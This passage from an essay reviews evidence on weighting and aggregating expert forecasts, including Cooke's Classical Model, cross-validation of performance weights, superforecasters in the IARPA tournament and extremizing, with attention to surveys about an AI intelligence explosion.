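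They also found that every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and that peer ratings could not identify this person. With only five to ten questions, though, somebody in a group of 20 will look accurate by luck. The scores covered only best guesses, so the study does not show whether high-status experts are better calibrated. Only one of 124 participants refused to be tested, which counters the practical objection that eminent people would not agree to it.

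### Academics forecasting an experiment

A larger study had enough forecasters to detect smaller effects. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) first ran an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker received one of 18 sets of instructions, which offered different payments or other motives, such as a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. About 550 workers received each set, so the average scores were precise.

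Before looking at the full results of their experiment, DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 academics in economics and psychology to predict them. The academics saw the workers' average scores under three sets of instructions and predicted the averages for the other 15. They had a chance of winning a cash prize, which was larger for smaller errors. Of the 314, 208 completed the forecasts. Their predictions were off by an average of 169 points, compared with an average worker score of about 1,940.

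Senior academics did no better than junior ones. Full professors' errors were about 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were about 24 points larger. After adjustment for citations, field and experience with the online platform, the gaps shrank to 11 and 18 points and were no longer statistically significant. The least-cited third of the group had the smallest errors, although the effect of citations was indistinguishable from zero after adjustment. Rushing does not appear to explain these results, because eminent academics spent as long on the survey as the others, and adjusting for time and effort barely changed the findings.

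Specialist knowledge didn't help either. Academics were no more accurate about a motive they had written a paper on, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error. Those who had used the online platform in their own research had no clear advantage.

DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics to predict how accurate different groups would be. The academics expected the 15 most-cited participants to be more accurate than average, but they were less accurate. The academics also expected PhD students to do clearly worse, but the students' average error was 168 points, practically the same as the academics' own. As in the workshops, experts agreed with one another about what makes a good forecaster and were mostly wrong.

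Later work on many more topics found a similar pattern. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so a reputation that comes from sounding sure may be a sign of lower accuracy. Accuracy in one study did help predict accuracy in others.

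In cancer research, specialists were if anything less accurate than other researchers when forecasting results in their own area. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) compared forecasts of whether published experiments would give significant results when repeated. Researchers whom the organisers had identified as experts on the particular study had a mean Brier score of 0.61, against 0.52 for those with only general expertise (lower is better). The difference could be due to chance, but both groups did worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. The specialists gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of their forecasts, against 51% for the others, so they seem to have been too optimistic about work close to their own.

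### How well does a short test work?

DellaVigna and Pope also used one question as a test of skill. The forecasters knew that workers averaged 2,029 points when they earned one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 when they earned ten cents. One of their 15 predictions was the average score at four cents per 100 points. A careful forecaster could infer that the answer lay between the two known figures, probably nearer the upper one. The true average was 2,132.

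Among online workers who acted as forecasters, each extra 100 points of error on this question was associated with about 31 extra points of error on the other questions. The figure was 24 points for students and 10 for academics. All three relationships were statistically significant, so even one question gave some information about a forecaster's accuracy on the others.

To pick out the best forecasters, DellaVigna and Pope then combined the four-cent question with other information, such as confidence and time spent on the survey. They fitted the selection rule to nine-tenths of each group and used it to predict accuracy in the remaining tenth, rotating the tenths until they had a prediction for everyone. The table gives average errors on the other 14 questions.

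| Group | Everyone | Predicted best fifth | Predicted best fifth, without the four-cent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 175 | 173 | 175 |
| Students | 189 | 148 | 166 |
| Online workers | 272 | 189 | 225 |

The selected students beat the academics, and the selected online workers came close to the academics' accuracy. Selecting among the academics made almost no difference, even though the rule also used their rank, citations and field. One likely reason is that the academics were already similar in skill. A short test can separate careful forecasters from careless ones, but separating people who are all fairly good takes more evidence.

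This limits how much the study supports performance weighting. A panel of established AI researchers resembles the academics in the first row, among whom one seed question was nearly useless. The study gives equally little support to reputation weighting, since rank and citations did no better.

Averaging forecasts reduced error far more than selecting individual forecasters. The average forecast of all 208 academics had an error of about 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averages of five randomly chosen academics had a typical error of 114 points, and averages of 20 had 99. An organiser with a small budget would have gained more accuracy by averaging five academics' forecasts than by trying to pick the best academic.

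These results may not apply widely. Pressing keys for small payments is an artificial task, and most respondents spent only about 20 minutes on the survey. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts may do better on subjects with more economic or institutional detail, or when they have time to deliberate. The forecasts were also single numbers, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

### The case for reputation weighting

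The most practical argument for reputation weighting is that it costs less than a full study. Cooke and colleagues asked whether citations could replace a study when there is no money for one, and said that further research was worthwhile. But equal weighting costs even less, and the seven panels give only a slight reason to prefer citations to it. Reputation can also cause problems if it decides who takes part. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) warns that choosing people by experience, self-rating and peer recommendation can produce panels of similar people with the same biases, and can exclude others who know the subject well. If panel members are wrong in the same direction, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error.

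Credentials may still be useful for deciding who is qualified to answer. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. DellaVigna and Pope's academics had much smaller errors than the online workers, whose errors averaged 272 points. But much of that gap arose because the workers guessed too low overall, and they ranked the instructions from least to most effective just as well as the academics did. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), experienced participants correctly classified 61% of claims and beginners 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a panel should probably require only modest credentials, and exceeding that minimum by a lot is no reason to give a forecaster extra weight.

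A better argument is that reputation should reflect knowledge where feedback is fast. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who put their names to predictions and learn within days whether they were right. They can learn from their mistakes, and their colleagues can see who makes the fewest. None of the three studies tested a field like this, so they don't refute the argument. DellaVigna and Pope point out that academics rarely record their forecasts of experimental results, and experts on nuclear accidents seldom see one. In such fields, people earn their reputations for things other than forecasting, such as discoveries, useful methods or clear writing.

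AI researchers get quick feedback on some of their work, such as whether a new training method improves a model, so a researcher's standing may be good evidence of accuracy on such questions. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy in predicting how fast progress would be after AI had taken over the research, because researchers have had no feedback on forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

The third argument is that eminent people may have private information. A senior employee of an AI company may have seen unreleased models and internal estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Such information could matter a great deal for a forecast about the next year or two. None of the three studies tests this argument properly, because their organisers chose questions whose answers the experts were not supposed to know.

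The closest evidence concerns familiarity with the setting rather than secret knowledge. DellaVigna and Pope had some online workers do the key-pressing task before forecasting, and those workers' errors were 24 points larger than the errors of workers who hadn't done it. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* (2021) gives a more favourable example. Teachers at English primary schools, who had daily experience of the schools but were not particularly eminent, answered seed questions and estimated contact between people in their schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. As a group they performed as well as many panels of professional experts. Fewer teachers than members of a medical panel of the same size had extremely low calibration scores, but the teachers' distributions were less informative.

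If access to information is what matters, citations and fame are poor measures of it. A junior engineer who works on an unreleased model may know more about it than a celebrated professor outside the company. An organiser could ask respondents what they have worked on and seen, then compare the forecasts of people with and without access. Where confidentiality allows, people could also share what they know before everyone makes a final forecast, as Burgman and colleagues' participants did. The information would then improve the whole group's answers, and the organiser wouldn't have to guess how much extra weight to give the people who had it.

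## Does performance weighting work on new questions?

An analyst who weights experts by performance assumes that those who did well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. The obvious test is to wait for the answer to the target question and see which weights gave the closer forecast, but this is rarely possible because organisations usually convene expert panels about things that nobody can measure in time. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) mentions only a few studies in which the answers to the target questions later became known.

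Researchers therefore split the seeds into two parts. They set the weights on the training part, then compare the performance-weighted pool with the equally weighted one on the test part. In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the performance-weighted pool's product of calibration and informativeness was about 14 times that of the equally weighted pool when both were scored on the same seeds used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on about 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, the ratio fell to 1.02.

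Most of these tests use studies that Cooke and his colleagues collected at Delft. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) presents the first 45, on subjects including nuclear safety, aerospace, banking, volcanoes and dams. Each study had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seeds. By 2020 there were also 49 newer studies, with 530 experts and 580 seeds between them.

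However many studies split the seed questions, they can only show whether skill carries over from one seed question to another, not whether it carries over to the target question. The gap between seed and target may be small when every question is about how radioactive material spreads, but it is much larger when the seed questions are about next year's benchmark scores and the target is an intelligence explosion.

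### Leaving out one question at a time

The dispute began with Clemen (2008), *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. Clemen removed one seed from a study, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the removed seed's answer. He repeated this for every seed and scored all the predictions together. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. A fair coin gives at least 9 heads in 14 tosses 21% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that performance weights are better. Cooke replied that he had checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them.

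Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to more of the Delft studies and got mixed results. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies. Their 2009 paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used 40 studies and found no significant difference from equal weights. Colson and Cooke object that some scores in these papers differ greatly from those in the published database, so calculation errors may have affected the results.

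Cooke's main objection is that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a seed shifts weight from experts who did well on it to experts who did badly, and the analyst then tests the pool on that seed.

Cooke illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their likelihoods are equal, so likelihood weights (which Cooke uses here for simplicity) are equal too and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert's likelihood becomes four times the second's. The pool then gives heads 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and the removed tail only 32%. Whichever toss the analyst removes, the pool gives its actual result 32%, so over ten tosses the pool's likelihood is about a hundredth of what equal weights would give.

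The example is less damaging than it looks, because Cooke chose a record with as many heads as tails. Suppose the analyst tosses a fair coin twice and uses each toss to set the weights for predicting the other. The pool gives each result 32% if the tosses differ and 68% if they match. These cases are equally likely, and a new toss would also be equally likely to get 32% or 68%. So in this example leaving one out is fair on average, although it is misleading for some records. The Classical Model's calibration score has no such guarantee, because it depends on all the left-out answers together.

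Cooke also points out that the procedure tests a different set of weights on each seed. In the atmospheric dispersion panel, the top expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 seeds was removed. This is a fair objection to the test, but such large variation is also a reason to distrust the weights.

Cooke ran his own test on 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, using the half-and-half splits described earlier for four of the nuclear safety panels. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons are not independent, because both halves of a study have the same experts. Counted by study, performance weights won both halves in nine, lost both in two and won one half in the other two. Leaving out those two ties, nine wins out of eleven would happen by chance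 about 3% of the time, which is still evidence for performance weights, but much weaker.

### Testing every split

In a 2014 paper, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani analysed 62 studies, trying every possible split of the seeds instead of choosing one. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 possible splits. Cooke reports that performance weights did better in 45 of the 62 studies. But many of the splits used only one or two seeds to set the weights, which no real study would do.

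Colson and Cooke therefore concentrated on training sets with 80% of the seeds. A study with ten seeds has 45 such training sets, each leaving two seeds for the test. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. Colson and Cooke also reported results for training sets of other sizes, so readers can see how much the choice of 80% matters. A pool's score is its calibration multiplied by its informativeness. The last column of the table gives the performance-weighted pool's score divided by the equally weighted pool's, averaged across studies.

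| Seeds used to set the weights | Studies with performance weights ahead | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| All, with no separate test | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |

Performance weights have an advantage in every row, but it is far smaller on new questions than on the seed questions used to set the weights. Results vary a great deal between studies. In one from San Diego, performance weights looked clearly better on the full set of seeds but did worse than equal weights out of sample for every size of training set. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who finds this pattern might use equal weights for that study, which seems a sensible precaution for any panel.

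In 2020, Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies and found performance weights ahead in 42, with an average ratio of 1.63. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so the two results aren't independent. But unless some of the earlier results changed, performance weights must have been ahead in all 16 added studies.

The strongest support comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who also designed the score they use to compare the pools. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the data are public. But a reader who cares more about calibration than narrow ranges could prefer equal weights based on the same results.

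### Narrower ranges and slightly worse calibration

In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pools had an average out-of-sample calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for the equally weighted pools. The performance-weighted pools still scored higher when calibration was multiplied by informativeness, because they were about twice as informative, with 90% ranges roughly half as wide.

The performance-weighted pools may have been noticeably overconfident, although Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest. Most of the test sets had only two or three seeds, and with so few, a small difference in the score can correspond to a large difference in how often the ranges contain the true value. On two independent seeds, a perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges contained only 75% of true values, with the misses split evenly between high and low,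 would still average about 0.44. A regulator worried about extreme outcomes might reasonably prefer a wider range that contains the true value more often.

Performance weights also improve single best estimates, though by less than the published figure. Cooke and colleagues report "a 65% reduction in prediction error" from using the median of the performance-weighted pool instead of the plain average of the experts' medians. The average's typical error was 1.65 times as large, which makes the reduction 39%. Most of that reduction comes from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians. As mentioned earlier, averaging medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so the typical error was only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights. Even this may overstate the benefit of performance weights,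 because Cooke and colleagues set them on the same seeds they used to measure the errors.

There is also some out-of-sample evidence on best estimates. According to Colson and Cooke, the 2014 analysis of every split covered 75 million predictions, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of them. This evidence is weaker than the number of predictions suggests, because they all reuse the seed questions from 62 studies.

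### The importance of one very good expert

Panels gain most from performance weighting when they contain one very good expert. Cooke and colleagues split the 49 studies by the best expert's calibration score. Where that score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool's out-of-sample product was typically 2.1 times that of the equally weighted pool. Where it was below 0.5, the ratio was typically 1.2. The numbers of experts and seeds mattered less.

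It can be hard to tell who the best expert is. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests can validate the method but not the weights in a particular study.

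### Do experts really differ in skill?

Under the random expert hypothesis, apparent differences in skill are only noise. One expert may have been tired, for example, while another happened to get questions that suited her. To test this, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, randomly assign the panel's answers to each seed question to imaginary experts, then score them as usual. If the differences between the real experts were only noise, the shuffled panels should score much like the real one.

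Experts E and G from the earlier example show why shuffling reveals real differences in skill. E had 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins, G had 5 in each, and their calibration scores averaged 0.5. Shuffling replaces an excellent forecaster and a terrible one with two mediocre imaginary experts, each of whom would typically have about 3, 7, 7 and 3 true values and score about 0.10. If E and G had been equally skilled, shuffling would have made little difference to the average score.

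Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded the median shuffled score for about half the panels and been in the top 5% for two or three. It exceeded the median for 42 panels and was in the top 5% for 20. So experts on most panels seem to differ in ways that persist from one seed to the next. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis may hold for about a fifth of panels.

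They then argue that this refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. Shuffling doesn't change an equally weighted pool, so they infer that anyone who defends equal weights must believe that experts don't differ. This doesn't follow, because experts could differ in skill and ten seeds could still be too few to measure the differences well enough to set useful weights. Shuffling also can't distinguish lasting skill from anything that affects an expert's whole session. An expert who was tired all day would do badly on most of the seeds, and the analyst could mistake this for a lack of ability.

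### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists who combine forecasts often find that a plain average does better than weights that should be better in theory. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. A common explanation is that the analyst has to estimate the weights from limited data, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than ideal weights would improve it.

Suppose two experts make independent errors that average out to zero. The first has an average squared error of 1 and the second has 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the pool an average squared error of

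0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.60

Equal weights give

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1.5 = 0.625

so even perfect knowledge of the experts' skill would reduce the error by only 4%. In practice the analyst has to estimate it. With ten seeds and normally distributed errors, the estimated weight for the first expert would typically be about 15 percentage points too high or too low. The pool's average squared error would then be about 0.65, which is worse than with equal weights. The analyst would need more than 20 seeds just to break even.

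The second row of the table repeats the calculation for two experts who differ more in skill.

| Experts' average squared errors | Best possible weights | Equal weights | Weights estimated from ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

When one expert is much better than the other, ten seed questions are enough to get most of the possible gain. This fits the Delft studies, where performance weights helped most on panels with an outstanding expert. Nobody knows in advance which row a panel of AI researchers would resemble.

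Calibration scores are noisy too. In simulations by Cooke, one expert is perfectly calibrated and another is so overconfident that their 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true values. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 14% of the time with ten seeds and 24% of the time with five.

Bolger and Rowe are among the main critics of performance weighting (*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, 2015). *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) summarises their argument that ten seeds are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. That standard is stricter than necessary, because weights can be useful even if they detect only large differences. But the number of seeds can overstate the evidence.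 *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that 18 to 21 correlated seeds in three studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### Discussion before averaging

An organiser can also try to improve the experts' answers before combining them. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, studied performance weighting and discussion in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Participants worked remotely in groups of about ten and estimated the probabilities of events. As in the six workshops on peer ratings, they answered privately before and after a discussion.

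Only one year, 2013–14, had enough data for Cooke's weights. Hanea and colleagues applied them to a group of people who had done best the year before. The weighted average had a slightly better Brier score than the plain average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. This group also did better than the other groups with equal weights, but again not significantly. So the study gives only slight support to weighting people already selected for accuracy.

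Most participants' scores improved after discussion. But no control group answered twice without discussing the questions, so thinking again may explain some or all of the improvement. People who posted more comments and shared more material had significantly better scores. Discussion may have made them more accurate, or conscientious people may both forecast better and take part more. The study doesn't show whether discussion helps more than weighting, but an organiser can use both.

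### A method without seed questions

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, propose a way to combine experts' forecasts without seed questions. They treat the experts' percentiles as data about a distribution representing the whole population of experts. The analyst starts with a prior, such as an even spread over the plausible range, and updates it with Bayes' theorem to estimate the middle of that distribution and its width on each side.

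The method can also adjust for experts who think alike. In an invented example from Wilson and colleagues, eight experts who reason similarly estimate a 33% to 49% chance that a pump will fail in a flood, while two others estimate about 10%. The plain average is 35%, but the method gives 30% because it gives the eight similar answers less weight than it would give eight independent ones. This could be useful in a survey about an intelligence explosion, where many respondents may have read the same arguments or work for the same company.

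Wilson and colleagues tested a version without such groups on the 45 original Delft studies, using the logarithmic score. They calculated a 99.9% probability that their method scores better on average than equal weights, and a 66% probability that it scores better on average than the Classical Model. The second figure is far from conclusive. They also tested the Classical Model by leaving out one seed at a time, the procedure that Cooke considers biased against it.

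If the new method is about as good as the Classical Model, organisers may prefer it because they don't have to find seed questions and experts don't have to answer them. But a study without seed questions gives a regulator no evidence about whether the study's experts, or their pooled forecasts, are well calibrated.

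## What geopolitical forecasting tournaments showed

The 49 newer Delft studies averaged about 11 experts and 12 seed questions. Political forecasting can supply far more data, because elections, wars and treaties keep producing questions that resolve within months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s and later helped lead the winning team in a tournament with thousands of forecasters.

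### Tetlock's study of political experts

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He collected 82,361 forecasts over about 20 years, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Collins describes the format in *Expert Political judgment*. A question might ask whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

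In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple rule that sets each outcome's probability to its past frequency, at least on changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the events got further away, but most questions looked no more than five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show experts doing no better than dart-throwing monkeys, although the Journal of Accountancy reported that it did.

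Tetlock also compared experts who were much in demand with obscure ones. The famous ones "were more overconfident than their colleagues", according to a passage Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*. Weighting these experts by fame would therefore have given extra influence to the more overconfident ones. Academic standing may be a better guide than media fame to what a person knows, but Tetlock also saw no reason to think that contributors to top journals were better at reading a developing situation than journalists or attentive newspaper readers.

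### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament for five university-based teams from 2011 to 2015. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in total. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

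*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament, which had 199 questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, during which volunteers could change their forecasts at any time. The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in the subject.

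The tournament used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the score used earlier. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's scores over days as well as questions, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

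In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. One group worked alone without training, as a control. People in other groups took a 45-minute course, saw how everyone else's forecasts were distributed, worked in teams, or did some combination of these. The training improved accuracy in both years. Volunteers who saw other people's forecasts did better than those who worked alone, and teams did better still. The teams' results are stronger evidence that discussion improves accuracy than the study by Hanea and colleagues, which had no control group. But the teams also received extra training in teamwork, which may account for some of their advantage.

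### Did the best forecasters stay ahead?

After the first year, the project picked the five most accurate people from each of its 12 groups, including three groups that had traded in a prediction market. These 60 people, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and spent the second year in five elite teams of 12. The table gives average scores in the second year, on the tournament's scale from 0 to 2, for questions open for at least a month.

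| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Regular teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were more accurate in their first week on a question than the control group was in its last. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters' lead shrank in the second year, as it should have if they had owed their places even partly to luck. A 2015 follow-up, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that they kept up their accuracy for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

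This is strong evidence of lasting differences between people, but it doesn't show that luck played no part in the selection. The project moved its best forecasters into new teams just as it began testing whether they would stay ahead. Working with other excellent forecasters probably improved their scores, which could have hidden some regression to the mean. To separate the two effects, the project would have had to leave some of the top 60 in their old groups.

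The superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, compared with 1.6 forecasts per question and 61 questions for members of regular teams. A good score in this tournament partly reflected willingness to keep following the news. An AI researcher who spends an hour on a survey and never returns to it may have the same ability but won't benefit from updating their forecasts.

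Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30% better than those of the intelligence community. That figure reflects both the forecasters and the method used to combine their forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much better a typical superforecaster is than a typical analyst.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts past performance first among the factors associated with accuracy. Domain expertise comes sixth, after updating often, taking time, working in a team and intelligence. But the past performance it refers to is "in the same broad domain", and the tournament's questions were all about world affairs.

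### From many forecasts to one

According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted old forecasts, and then pushed the average away from 50%, a step statisticians call extremizing.

The weights depended on each person's track record and behaviour, as Pavel Atanasov, one of the project's researchers, explained in Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate than Prediction Markets*. One useful behaviour was how often someone updated their forecasts, which *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists among the main predictors of accuracy. The analyst can see this before any question resolves.

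The discount reduces the weight of old forecasts, which people may have made and then forgotten. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the first year and multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that passed, leaving 36% of the original weight after two days and less than 3% after a week. A new forecast entirely replaced the same person's old one.

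Suppose three volunteers, H, J and K, forecast the same event, and H's record has earned double weight.

| Volunteer | Forecast | Weight for record | Age in days | Discount | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67.6% |
| J | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 20.3% |
| K | 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 12.2% |

The plain average is 63.3% and the weighted average is 72.3%. To extremize an average *p*, the analyst calculates

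*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This is the same as converting the probability to odds, raising the odds to the power *a*, and converting back. If *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Baron and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 2.5. The odds are 0.723 / 0.277 = 2.61, and 2.61 to the power 2.5 is about 11, so the final forecast is 11/12, or about 92%. That is higher than any of the three volunteers' own forecasts, whereas a weighted average can't exceed the highest of them.

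### Why extremizing can help

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent clue that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both clues would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and arrive at 84%. Extremizing the average with *a* = 2 gives the same answer. Each forecaster was right to stop at 70% with one clue, and the average is too close to 50% only because the two together know more than either does alone.

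If both forecasters had found the same clue, the right answer would have been 70%, and extremizing would have made the group overconfident. The best value of *a* therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

Baron and colleagues also give a reason for extremizing that doesn't depend on differences in information. If the best available forecast is 99%, a careless forecaster can overshoot by at most one percentage point but can undershoot by up to 99. Random errors therefore pull the average towards 50%. They don't pull the median this way, because as many people err upwards as downwards. Extremizing still improved the median too, which suggests that differences in information also mattered.

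To measure the effect, they split the forecasters on each of 80 yes-or-no questions into those who rated their own expertise on that question highly and those who didn't. They then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best average Brier score.

| Forecasters | Method | Best *a* | Score before extremizing | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
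| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The self-rated experts needed less extremizing, as expected if each already had more of the available information. They did better than the others before extremizing and slightly worse after it. Baron and colleagues chose the extremizing parameter *a* on the same questions they used for scoring, which makes the results look better than they would on new questions, but fitting one number to 80 questions can cause only a little overfitting.

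Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, then extremize the result by moving it closer to 0 or 1. Their method has one adjustable number, and they tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

### Why it could go badly wrong for an intelligence explosion

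The formula pushes every forecast away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters started near 50%. Suppose two people with independent evidence each give an event a 10% chance. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and combining that evidence gives a probability of about 1%. But if both started at 1%, each found strong evidence for the event, enough to multiply its odds by 11. Together, their evidence raises the odds from 1/99 to 121/99, a probability of 55%.

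The tournament's organisers could usually ignore this problem, because a wrong value of *a* would soon have shown up in the scores. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have no agreed starting point and no resolved questions from which to estimate *a*. Many respondents have also read the same arguments, so their information overlaps. With *a* = 2.5, extremizing would turn an average forecast of 10% into 0.4%, and a regulator might dismiss a risk that every respondent considered serious.

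The correction can also go in the wrong direction. Baron and colleagues mention later cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. The online essay *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also objects that *a* gives the analyst an extra number to choose. An organiser could publish the unextremized pool as the main result, and readers could then apply a correction if they can justify one.

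### How much did the weights add?

Performance weighting was only one part of the project's method, although the project's success is often cited in its favor. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper by Atanasov and colleagues, compared prediction polls, in which people state probabilities, with prediction markets, in which they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to one system or the other, forecast 261 events over two seasons.

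The market price was more accurate than the plain average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers had discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result, a correction that includes extremizing. The experiment shows that a plain average of tournament forecasts could be improved a lot. But the researchers applied all three steps to the polls that beat the market, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights alone.

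The results from Baron and colleagues give a better idea of what the other steps can do. Extremizing the mean cut the Brier score by 21% for the self-rated experts and 29% for the other forecasters, without any weights for past accuracy. (These averages already discounted old forecasts.)

In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, 2014), the best method that treated all forecasters alike corrected each forecast with the same formula and then averaged the log odds. It improved on the Brier score of a plain average by 26.7% and did better than the plain average on 86% of problems. A version that allowed for differences between individuals improved the Brier score by 28.2% and did better on 85% of problems. Knowing who had made each forecast therefore added very little once everyone had received the same correction. The individual version adjusts how each person uses the probability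 scale rather than how much that person's opinion counts, so it doesn't directly test performance weights.

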